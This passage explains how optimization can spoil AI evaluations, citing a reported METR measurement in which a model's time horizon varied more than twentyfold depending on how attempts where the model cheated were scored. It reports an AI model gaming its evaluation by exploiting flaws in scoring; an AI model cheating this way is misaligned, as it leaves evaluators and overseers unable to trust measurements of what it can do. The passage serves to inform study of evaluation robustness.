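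Optimization can also spoil the measurements people use to judge AI systems. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026 it reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR considered neither figure robust. The gap shows that a capable model can exploit flaws in a score often enough to change the result by a factor of more than 20, though not that the model would cause a disaster elsewhere.
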